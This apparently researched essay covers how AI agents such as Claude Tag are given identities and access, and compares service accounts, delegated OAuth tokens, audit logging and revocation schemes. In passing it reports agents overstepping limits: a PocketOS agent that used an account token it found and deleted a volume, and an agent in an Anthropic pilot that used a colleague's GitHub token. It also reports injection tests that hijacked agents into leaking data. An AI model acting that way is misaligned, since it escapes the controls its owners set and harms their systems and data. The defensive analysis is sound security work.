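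The day after the launch, Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag*, by Noah Zweben of the Claude Code team, explained the access model. Claude's messages appear in Slack under the name of the Claude app, and its pull requests belong to the Claude GitHub App. To query a company's data warehouse, Claude uses a service account that an administrator creates. The administrator chooses which tools and repositories Claude can use across the Slack workspace and can change these for individual channels. Each private channel has a separate identity, while a workspace's public channels share one. Claude might therefore be able to read contracts when working in the legal team's private channel but not in the engineers' channel.

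In a one-to-one direct message, Claude uses the requester's own Claude account and the connections they have added there. Other services record its actions under the requester's name, except that the author of a pull request is now the GitHub App. In mid-July, Anthropic's *How agent identity works* still listed the requester as the author, but Anthropic changed this later that month. Claude still acts with the requester's authority, because it can reach only the repositories connected to their account. Because the requester is no longer the author, their approval might now count in a repository that requires one.

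Since September 24, Claude has also been able to use the requester's own connections in a channel, according to *Claude Tag*, a blogger's notes on the product. In one of Anthropic's examples, Priya asks Claude to compare a plan in her Google Drive with what her team has shipped. Claude reads the team's pull requests with the channel's GitHub access and the plan with Priya's Drive access, so one task leaves records under two names.

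| Where the request comes from | Whose access Claude uses | Name in the other service's records |
|---|---|---|
| A channel or group message | Claude's own accounts | Claude's account |
| A channel or group message, if the requester allows use of their own connections | Claude's accounts, plus the requester's connections | Claude's account or the requester, depending on which access Claude used |
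| A one-to-one message from someone with a Claude account | The requester's | The requester, except on pull requests |
| A one-to-one message from someone without a Claude account (for a limited time) | Claude's own accounts | Claude's account |

### Why Claude doesn't act as the user

Zweben gives two reasons. One is that agents increasingly work alone. By Anthropic's estimate, the length of task they can reliably complete has doubled about every four months. They now schedule their own work and respond to events long after the requester has logged off. A borrowed login would have to stay valid for days or weeks, and the records would attribute the agent's actions to someone who was asleep. If that person left the company, closing their account would stop the job.

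The other reason is that no one person's permissions are the right ones to apply in a shared channel. Zweben describes three engineers and a product manager debugging a problem together. If Claude took on the permissions of whoever wrote last, it could gain access to a file with one message and lose it with the next. If it combined everyone's permissions, the product manager could read whatever any of the engineers could.

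When Claude starts work that nobody asked for, no employee's account would be the right one to use. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* describes one engineer posting a theory about a problem and another posting evidence for it. Neither message is meant for Claude, but Claude can open a thread and start investigating.

Unattended work is a stronger argument for giving Claude Tag its own account than shared channels are. Most requests in a channel have one identifiable author, and software can act as that person. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026) points out that Slack's GitHub integration works this way, so each user sees only what their own account can open. Tenable, a security company that partners with Anthropic, recommends this per-user approach where the task allows it. Anthropic's September change also depends on knowing whose request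 Claude is working on.

### One request, from Slack to a data warehouse

Suppose Ana tags Claude in a channel and asks for a chart of last week's signups. Claude starts a session for that thread in a sandbox, which contains none of the credentials the administrator supplied. To get the numbers, Claude queries the warehouse through a program called Agent Proxy.

Agent Proxy checks the query's destination against the administrator's rules. If a stored credential applies, the proxy attaches it and forwards the query to the warehouse. The warehouse runs the query under Claude's service account, and Claude posts the chart in the thread. The proxy blocks requests to any address the rules don't allow, and Claude names the blocked address in the thread so an administrator can add it. Requests to GitHub go through a separate proxy, which limits Claude to the channel's repositories and some public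 ones.

This proxy, like the one Anthropic described for Claude Code, keeps credentials away from the agent, but it does less to limit what Claude can read. An administrator can let a credential fetch data but not delete it, or restrict the credential to certain web addresses. These rules apply to the type of request, not to the records that come back. Anthropic tells administrators who want to keep Claude out of a folder not to give Claude's account access to it.

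The request leaves traces in four places:

| Record | What it contains | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Slack thread | Ana's message and Claude's reply | Usually omits the details of the query |
| Session transcript | The prompts, Claude's responses, and its tool calls with their results | Available only on the Enterprise plan, with Anthropic's Compliance API turned on |
| Network events in Claude Tag's settings | Claude's requests to other systems | Can miss requests |
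| Warehouse's audit log | The query, under Claude's service account | Does not name Ana |

An investigator who starts from the warehouse's log therefore has to match it with another record to find Ana. Curity's *AI Agent Access Control* makes this objection to Claude Tag, arguing that the connected service identifies either the agent or the user but never both. Curity sells identity software, but Anthropic's manual supports the point by stating that no log lists every task with the person who asked for it.

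With a transcript, the investigator can look for the same query and trace it back to Ana's message. Without one, the investigator has to compare times, which may not show whose request led to the query if Ana and Ben asked for similar charts within a few minutes of each other. The network address won't help either, because Claude's requests leave Anthropic's network from a shared range of addresses, as Pluto Security, a security vendor, explains.

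According to Anthropic's manual, the export of network events is "best effort", and a missing entry does not show that Claude made no request. The company's help article, however, describes a view that lists "all network calls".

Administrators can shorten the search by creating a separate warehouse account for each channel and naming it after the channel. On GitHub, Claude's commits and pull requests link to the Slack thread they came from. But Claude uses the same GitHub App in every channel, and the blogger's notes record a complaint on Hacker News that audit logs therefore can't show which channel's Claude acted. Anthropic mentions the links only for commits and pull requests, so other actions, such as closing an issue, may not have them.

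### What a colleague can read through Claude

Claude Tag can also let employees see things their own accounts can't open. Zweben says that if a channel's Claude can read a repository, a channel member without access to that repository can ask Claude to read it. Anthropic confirms in the manual that Claude can summarize a document for someone whose own account can't open it, as long as the channel's connection can.

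Suppose a finance channel's Claude can open the payroll folder, and someone invites Ben to the channel to answer a question about pricing. Ben can now ask Claude about salaries. Every access check passes, because Ben is allowed to use Claude and Claude is allowed to read the folder, but nobody decided that Ben should see the payroll. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, calls this "authorization laundering". It adds that people join channels for visibility or convenience, and that companies rarely map who can use each channel's Claude.

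An administrator could reply that connecting the payroll folder to the channel was a decision to share it with the channel's members. Companies already share access this way with older tools, such as bots that let anyone in a channel release new versions of software. But these bots each do one fixed job, whereas Claude can answer almost any question about what it can read. The administrator also makes the decision only once, and it then applies to everyone who joins the channel later.

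The problem is larger in a public channel because anyone in the workspace can usually join. Tenable quotes Anthropic's warning that the channel's join policy then effectively controls access, and that elevated credentials belong in private channels.

Tenable reported in July that, for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reuses the credential of the administrator who connected it. If that credential belongs to the administrator's everyday account, the whole channel can read the administrator's files through Claude, and Google would record the administrator as the reader. This is impersonation again, but now many people can direct the agent. Anthropic tells administrators to create a dedicated account for Claude in each service, but this protects only companies whose administrators do so.

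### Anthropic's replies

Zweben suggests limiting each channel's Claude to what its least-privileged member may see. This closes the gap but also restricts what Claude can do for everyone else in the channel. If ten engineers can open 30 repositories and a contractor in their channel can open two, Claude can open only two. The administrator also has to check the setting again whenever someone joins. The same post notes that the teams that get the most out of Claude give it generous access from the start, so a company that follows the stricter advice gives up some of the product's value.

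A company can also restrict who may ask Claude for things. By default, anyone in a channel with Claude can, although Claude is off in channels that include outside guests. Customers on the Team plan can require membership of their Claude organization, and Enterprise customers can also restrict Claude by role. According to Anthropic, the role setting applies across the workspace and can't be used to choose who may ask in a single channel. Anthropic's built-in roles all include Claude Tag, so an administrator has to move people to a custom role to exclude them. Even then, excluded people can read Claude's replies to others in channels they belong to.

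Anthropic's third reply, in June, was that it planned to add an "identity-aware overlay", which would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requester's own permissions allowed it. It also planned to let users approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. Tenable describes these as optional additions to the model.

Anthropic does not appear to have released the overlay. The Cloud Security Alliance described both features as unreleased in August. Anthropic's *Release notes* through November 12 mention neither, but this is weak evidence because they also omit the September change to channels. The manual is better evidence because in early December it still stated that what Claude can do never changes based on who asked.

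The September feature is easy to mistake for the overlay because it also uses the requester's permissions. Suppose the channel's Claude can open the pricing and payroll folders, and Ben's account can open pricing and sales:

| Arrangement | Folders Claude can open for Ben |
|---|---|
| June 2026 model | Pricing, payroll |
| Since September, if Ben allows use of his own connection | Pricing, payroll, sales |
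| With the planned overlay | Pricing |

The September feature adds Ben's access to the channel's, while the overlay would limit Claude to what both allow. The feature helps with tools that an administrator would rather not connect to a channel, because each person can bring their own access. But it weakens Zweben's June promise that a shared channel could never become "a side door into someone's private documents", because that promise depended on keeping personal credentials out of channels.

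Anthropic has Claude ask Ben before using his connections, and other people's requests can't use them. Ben can review each result before Claude posts it. If he chooses automatic posting instead, Claude holds back results that look sensitive, but the check does not consider whether other people in the channel have the same access as Ben. Administrators have no setting to turn the feature off, but they can remove a service from the organization's connections altogether.

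### Cutting off Claude's access

The clearest advantage of separate accounts is that an agent's access is easier to revoke. If Claude has been using Ana's token, her company can't stop it without also breaking her report script. With Claude Tag, an administrator can disable Claude's identity instead of managing permissions across many users' accounts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Tag gives AI agents independent identities* (2026) explains.

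Administrators can group credentials into bundles and delete a bundle to remove its credentials from every channel that uses it. However, Anthropic warns that running sessions may keep a deleted credential for a short time. Deleting Anthropic's stored copy also would not normally cancel the credential at the service that issued it.

Curity has a more basic objection, that Claude's service accounts remain valid between tasks, when nobody needs them. It argues that companies handling sensitive data need access that expires with the task. Keeping credentials out of the sandbox makes them harder to steal, but it doesn't stop someone from asking Claude to use them. A scheduled job also runs with the channel's credentials, so it would presumably continue after the person who set it up leaves the company.

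### When acting as the user gives the better record

Dust, a company whose platform lets businesses build AI agents, made the opposite choice nine months before Claude Tag. *GitHub Tool now supports personal credentials* (2025) announced on September 19 that issues and comments Dust's agents created on GitHub would appear as the user's instead of as those of a bot called dust-agent. Dust said this made audit trails "clearer". Anthropic's manual makes nearly the same claim for the reverse arrangement, listing "clean audit" among the benefits of recording actions under a service account.

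Both can be right, because they improve different parts of the record. If 200 employees used Dust's shared bot, GitHub would show one name for all of them, and a reader with a question about a comment could not tell whom to contact. Personal credentials fix that and limit the agent to what its user can open, so Ben could not use it to read Ana's private repositories. But with personal credentials, GitHub's record may not separate what Ana wrote from what an agent wrote for her, and that distinction mattered when her company had to explain the customers download.

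Dust's arrangement gives the better record when one person asks for something, sees the result and is prepared to take responsibility for it. A comment that Ana requests and reads before it goes out is reasonably hers. The arrangement would be a poor choice for a job that runs every night, since the record would name Ana for results she may never have seen.

Claude's own accounts are better for scheduled jobs, work that several people direct, and work that Claude starts without a request. They also suit a security team that wants to see everything the agent did, or to stop it without locking out an employee. They are a poor choice where it matters most who asked to see a record, such as when several nurses share an agent that can open patients' files.

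Anthropic has divided access in a similar way since September. Scheduled jobs use Claude's accounts, while personal connections work only for their owner's requests. Ana's signups chart falls between the two because Ana asked for it but Claude used the channel's connection. The warehouse therefore recorded only Claude. Recording the request under Ana's name would have hidden Claude's role, unless the warehouse accepted a token that named them both.

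## Tokens that name both the person and the agent

To record both Ana and Claude, the data warehouse would need a token that names both, and some assurance that the agent did not invent either name. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin et al.), the standard that also defines impersonation and delegation, describes how an agent can get such a token.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

The exchange happens at an authorization server, the part of a login system that issues tokens. Suppose an employee, Alex, asks an agent called engineering-assistant to fetch a file from the company's document service.

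1. The agent sends the authorization server Alex's token (the subject_token) and its own (the actor_token). It can also state which service it wants to use and which permissions it needs.
2. The server checks both tokens and decides whether this agent may act for Alex. Alex's token can contain a field, may_act, that identifies who may do so.
3. The server returns a new token, which the agent sends to the document service.

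The new token is a short list of fields, which the server normally signs:

| Field | Contents | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| iss | The company's authorization server | Who issued the token |
| aud | The document service | Where the token is valid |
| exp | 10:05 | When it expires |
| scope | Read documents | What it permits |
| sub | alex | The subject, whose authority the agent uses |
| act | sub: engineering-assistant | The actor, who uses that authority |

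Alex's name is better evidence here than in a commit's co-author line, because the authorization server takes it from a token it has checked, and the signature would reveal any later change. But the name proves only that the agent had a valid token of Alex's. Under the standard, an exchange normally leaves the original token valid, so an agent that kept Alex's token from a morning task could exchange it again in the afternoon for something Alex never requested.

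If the agent sends only Alex's token, the result can only be impersonation: a new token with alex in the sub field and no act field. This is still safer than a copy of Alex's login, because the server can limit the new token to one service and a short time (one of the standard's examples lasts a minute). Sending the agent's own token as well does not guarantee delegation, because the standard lets the server decide whether to include both names.

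Some services use the client_id, which identifies the application that requested the token, to infer which agent is acting. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, points out that this fails when one registered application runs many agents.

If engineering-assistant asks a second agent, diagram-agent, to draw something from the file, diagram-agent can make its own token exchange. Alex remains the subject, diagram-agent becomes the actor, and engineering-assistant moves inside diagram-agent's act field. In a chain of any length, the current actor is outermost and the earliest is innermost.

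### Alex asks for an HR document

Alex belongs to the engineering and HR groups. Engineering-assistant may read only engineering files. Alex asks it for the company's salary bands, which are in an HR document. The outcome depends on which token reaches the document service:

| | Copy of Alex's token | Agent's service account | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| sub | alex | engineering-assistant | alex |
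| act | None | None | engineering-assistant |
| Whose groups the service checks | Alex's | The agent's | Both, and both must have access |
| Decision | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Log entry | alex read salary-bands | engineering-assistant denied salary-bands | alex, through engineering-assistant, denied salary-bands |

With the copied token, the agent's limit has no effect because the service can't detect the agent. With the service account, the service enforces the limit, but a security team that found ten refused requests in the log would not know whom to ask about them.

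The service account does worse when the person has less access than the agent, as Ben did in the finance channel. If Sam, who is only in HR, asks for an engineering design, the service account lets the agent open it. A copy of Sam's token or a delegated token would prevent this, but only the delegated token handles both requests correctly.

Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) describes a demonstration of this rule. A user named Bob, in the finance and admin groups, can open three of five test documents directly. He can open only two through an agent limited to finance and engineering, so he has to fetch the admin document himself. The demonstration also refuses any request that has no user behind it, which would rule out the scheduled jobs that Claude Tag runs under its own accounts.

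RFC 8693 does not include the two-permission rule. It lets a service consider both the subject and the current actor, but leaves the decision to the service. It also doesn't specify what the service should log. If the document service copied only the sub field into its log, the delegated request would appear as Alex's alone, just as it would with a copied token.

Services also have to agree on which name goes in which field. Red Hat puts the agent in the sub field and the person in act, the reverse of the standard. This mistake does little harm when there are only two parties, because the service checks both anyway. In Red Hat's example of a longer chain, one agent is the subject, another is the actor, and the user, Alice, is inside the second agent's act field. Under RFC 8693, services must ignore anyone at that depth when deciding on access, so a service that followed the standard would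 accept Red Hat's token without checking Alice's permissions.

Even when a log correctly names both the person and the agent, it can be unclear who is responsible. According to Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, accountability becomes ambiguous when an agent uses a person's delegated identity in systems the person isn't watching. The log entry for the salary bands would show that the agent requested the document with Alex's authority, but not whether Alex had asked for it or the agent had decided it was useful.

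### Consent and current permissions at Block

Block, the company behind Square and Cash App, has built a system that also records what each person has agreed to delegate. Block's *Who's Asking?* gives the example of an engineer who lets a tool for investigating outages read build results and draft changes, but not deploy to production.

When the tool sends a delegated token to a service, Block's system looks up the engineer's current permissions and the permissions the engineer has agreed to give this tool. The tool gets only those on both lists. If the engineer loses a permission, the tool loses it too, even if the token has not expired. Without a record of consent, the tool can do nothing. The engineer can withdraw consent at any time. This also addresses the problem of an agent exchanging an old token for a new purpose, at least when that purpose is outside the agreed list.

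Block has not finished extending the system. When an engineer is waiting for the answer to a short request, the tool can forward the engineer's own identity token. The service then receives the engineer's identity but not the tool's, and the limits of the engineer's consent do not yet apply. Block identifies the tool and applies those limits only when it uses the token exchange, for work that continues after the request ends.

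### Drafts of a common standard

Block controls both the agents and the services they call, so it can choose its own format. Agents that use other companies' services need a format that everyone accepts. In the OpenID Foundation's October 2025 paper, South recommends explicit "on-behalf-of" procedures, in which an agent proves what a user has delegated to it. The paper finds existing OAuth adequate for an agent that works inside one company while the user waits, but less suited to agents that cross company boundaries, work long after the request, or serve several people at once. It also urges vendors not to build their own separate identity systems.

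The closest match to that recommendation is *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Dissanayaka also contributed to the OpenID paper. Under the draft, an application would name the specific agent when it asked for the user's consent, and the agent would have to prove its identity before it received a token. Alex would therefore approve engineering-assistant itself, whereas RFC 8693 does not require Alex to approve anything. The draft expired in February 2026, six months after its last revision. A similar proposal, *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025), expired in April.

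According to the IETF's *Minutes interim-2026-oauth-03* (2026), George Fletcher told the OAuth working group on June 1 that 32 drafts on agents and delegation had appeared in six months, too many for one person to read. He argued that the group needed something more capable than the sub and act fields. Another participant, Bjorn Hjelm, complained that people were proposing solutions before agreeing on the problem.

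The IETF's steering group had by then proposed adding the subject to the OAuth group's official work. The draft charter in the IESG's *WG Review* (2026), dated May 21, covers agents working for users, including across organizations, but sets target dates only for other documents. The OAuth group's July agenda still included a presentation on use cases and gaps (IETF, 2026).

Later drafts are more modest. McGuinness proposes a consistent way to write the act field, with a label that shows whether a name belongs to a person, a service or an AI agent. That version of the draft was due to expire on November 1. Xue's *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026) combines several OAuth extensions so that a token can come with evidence of the user's consent. Kumar's *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (2026) uses existing fields and narrows an agent's authority through token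 exchange.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply existing standards to agents and adds no new protocol. The IETF working group on identity for running programs adopted it and had replaced it with the group's own version by September. Adoption commits the group to working on the document, which is still a draft.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. It launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, and its cybersecurity center has published a concept paper on agent identity. According to a developer's blog post, *AI agent identity needs SPIFFE and OAuth, not one key*, the center asks in the paper whether existing standards are enough or agents need new ones. Otsuka and colleagues found in April that the paper identified five areas of focus but gave no implementation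 guidance.

### A recorded chain can still widen access

Otsuka and colleagues think OAuth handles a single delegation well but not a chain of them. To see why, suppose that in Alex's example diagram-agent may read both engineering and HR files. While drawing the picture, it decides it needs the salary bands and requests them with a token that names Alex as the subject, itself as the actor and engineering-assistant as an earlier actor.

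The document service ignores the earlier actor, as the standard requires. It checks Alex, who is in HR, and diagram-agent, which is allowed to read HR files, and releases the document. Alex had given the task to an agent that could not open HR files, but that agent got access to one by asking diagram-agent for help. The log would list all three names in the correct order.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) distinguishes recording a delegation chain from narrowing it. Each link should allow only actions that the previous link allowed and that the new agent may also take. In Alex's chain, that leaves only engineering files. An authorization server can enforce this by limiting engineering-assistant's token to engineering files and refusing to issue a wider token in any later exchange. RFC 8693 permits such a policy but does not require it. In Red Hat's demonstration, the service instead checks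 every party in the chain, which gives the right answer here but departs from the standard.

Muruaga's second objection is that an authorization server evaluates a request when it issues the token, before the agent has used it. A token might permit an agent to read documents and send email. A service that checks each request separately would allow both, even if the agent reads a confidential design and then emails it to someone outside the company.

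Muruaga's system therefore keeps a history of the session and refuses forbidden combinations of actions. Muruaga tested it by inserting an attacker's command into agents' work after their first legitimate step. In one set of tests, 75% to 100% of attempts to leak data succeeded without the system, depending on the type of work, and none succeeded with it. With the system, the agents also completed less of their ordinary work, by 8.6 percentage points in one configuration and 13.9 in another.

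These tests concern hijacked agents, but an agent that misjudges a task could make the same requests. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of forbidden combinations, and people who write such lists miss things. PocketOS had forbidden destructive Git commands but had not thought to forbid deleting a volume.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds cases in which circumstances change after approval. A message can wait in a queue while someone withdraws permission to send it. A second agent can continue working after the first has changed its plan. An agent can still have a saved copy of a document after losing access to the original. Block's check of current permissions would help with requests the agent has yet to make, but not with a copy it already has.

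### Withdrawing one link

Revoking a person's token should also revoke the tokens that agents obtained through it, but RFC 8693 does not require this. A token exchange creates no lasting connection between the old token and the new one. If Alex's company revokes Alex's login token, the tokens that engineering-assistant and diagram-agent obtained through it may keep working until they expire, unless the authorization server passes the revocation on.

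Passing on a withdrawal of authority is harder when an agent has received authority from more than one source. Suppose a company authorizes a release agent and a support agent, and both authorize the same search agent. The search agent passes some work to a summary agent run by an outside supplier. The company then withdraws the release agent's authorization of the search agent.

A simple method cancels everything below the withdrawn link, so the search and summary agents would both stop, although the support agent still needs them and is entitled to use them. A company that avoids this problem by cancelling only its own agents cancels too little. If the support agent had never authorized the search agent, the supplier's summary agent should also lose access, but the cancellation would not reach it.

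Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule that handles both cases. Start from the company and follow every valid link to find the agents it has authorized, directly or through others. Remove the withdrawn link and do the same again. The agents that appear the first time but not the second lose their access. In the notation of the paper, where *G* is the whole network of links, *e* is the withdrawn link and the backslash means "without", the set of agents to cut off is:

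reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

In the example, the search and summary agents are still reachable through the support agent, so nobody loses access:

| Link or links withdrawn | VERA cuts off | Cancelling everything below cuts off | Cancelling only within the company cuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to search | Nobody | Search, summary | Search |
| Release to search, if support never authorized search | Search, summary | Search, summary | Search |
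| Release to search and support to search, together | Search, summary | Search, summary | Search |

In the third case, software has to remove both links before it checks which agents to cut off. If it applied VERA's rule to each link separately, it would find each time that the search agent still had the other link, and would cut off nobody. In tests on random networks, calculating the withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases.

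Each organization signs the links it creates so that an outside supplier can check the result. The organization running the receiving agent also signs a list of the links it has accepted, so nobody can hide a link that would keep an agent active. Checking this evidence took about half a second for a network of 2,000 agents. A system checks it once per withdrawal, not for every action an agent takes.

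Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows they had built with LangGraph, a toolkit for connecting agents. In 320 cases where the affected agent had a second source of authority, VERA always preserved its access, while cancelling everything below the link always removed it. The tests show that the rule works as designed, but they do not measure how often real companies share agents in this way, because the researchers designed the workflows.

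VERA determines who should lose access but does not notify other systems. The supplier's systems would continue to accept the summary agent until they received notice of the withdrawal. The rule also requires only one valid link, which would be wrong where two managers must both approve an agent.

It can also blur attribution. After the release agent's link is gone, the search agent remains authorized through the support agent. A check that tests only whether the search agent is still authorized would therefore let it continue the release agent's old task. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that authority tied to a particular path needs a different rule. To stop the task as well as remove the link, a company would need each request to identify the delegation it relied on.

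### Where an ordinary token still works

A delegated token restricts an agent only when the agent uses that token. The agent at PocketOS could still have used the account token it found even if the company had also given it a delegated one, and the agent in Anthropic's pilot could still have used a colleague's GitHub token.

Delegated tokens can also leak. Many are bearer tokens, like the examples in RFC 8693, so a thief who copied one could use it until it expired. The thief's actions would appear in the log under Alex and engineering-assistant. Red Hat's *Wiring zero trust identity for AI agents* (2026) describes a defense in which each program must also present its own certificate, which it renews every hour. A stolen token is useless without a certificate that the service accepts.

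Red Hat concedes that the design has a gap where the company's own systems end. GitHub, Slack and Amazon's file storage use their own credentials and do not accept Red Hat's delegated tokens, so a gateway has to convert the tokens into those credentials. South found the same gap in the Model Context Protocol, where a server that connects an agent to GitHub often logs in with a custom method.

The credential the gateway uses therefore determines what the outside service records. GitHub, for example, would record two names only if the gateway used an app that Alex had authorized. Otherwise, the company's own log could still contain both names, but an investigator would have to match its entries with GitHub's, as with the warehouse query that Claude ran for Ana.

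A company can keep agents from using ordinary tokens on services that let customers refuse them. Barring classic personal tokens on GitHub would have stopped the agent in Anthropic's pilot if the colleague's token was a classic one. Railway's post about the PocketOS deletion mentions no setting that would have made Railway refuse Crane's token.
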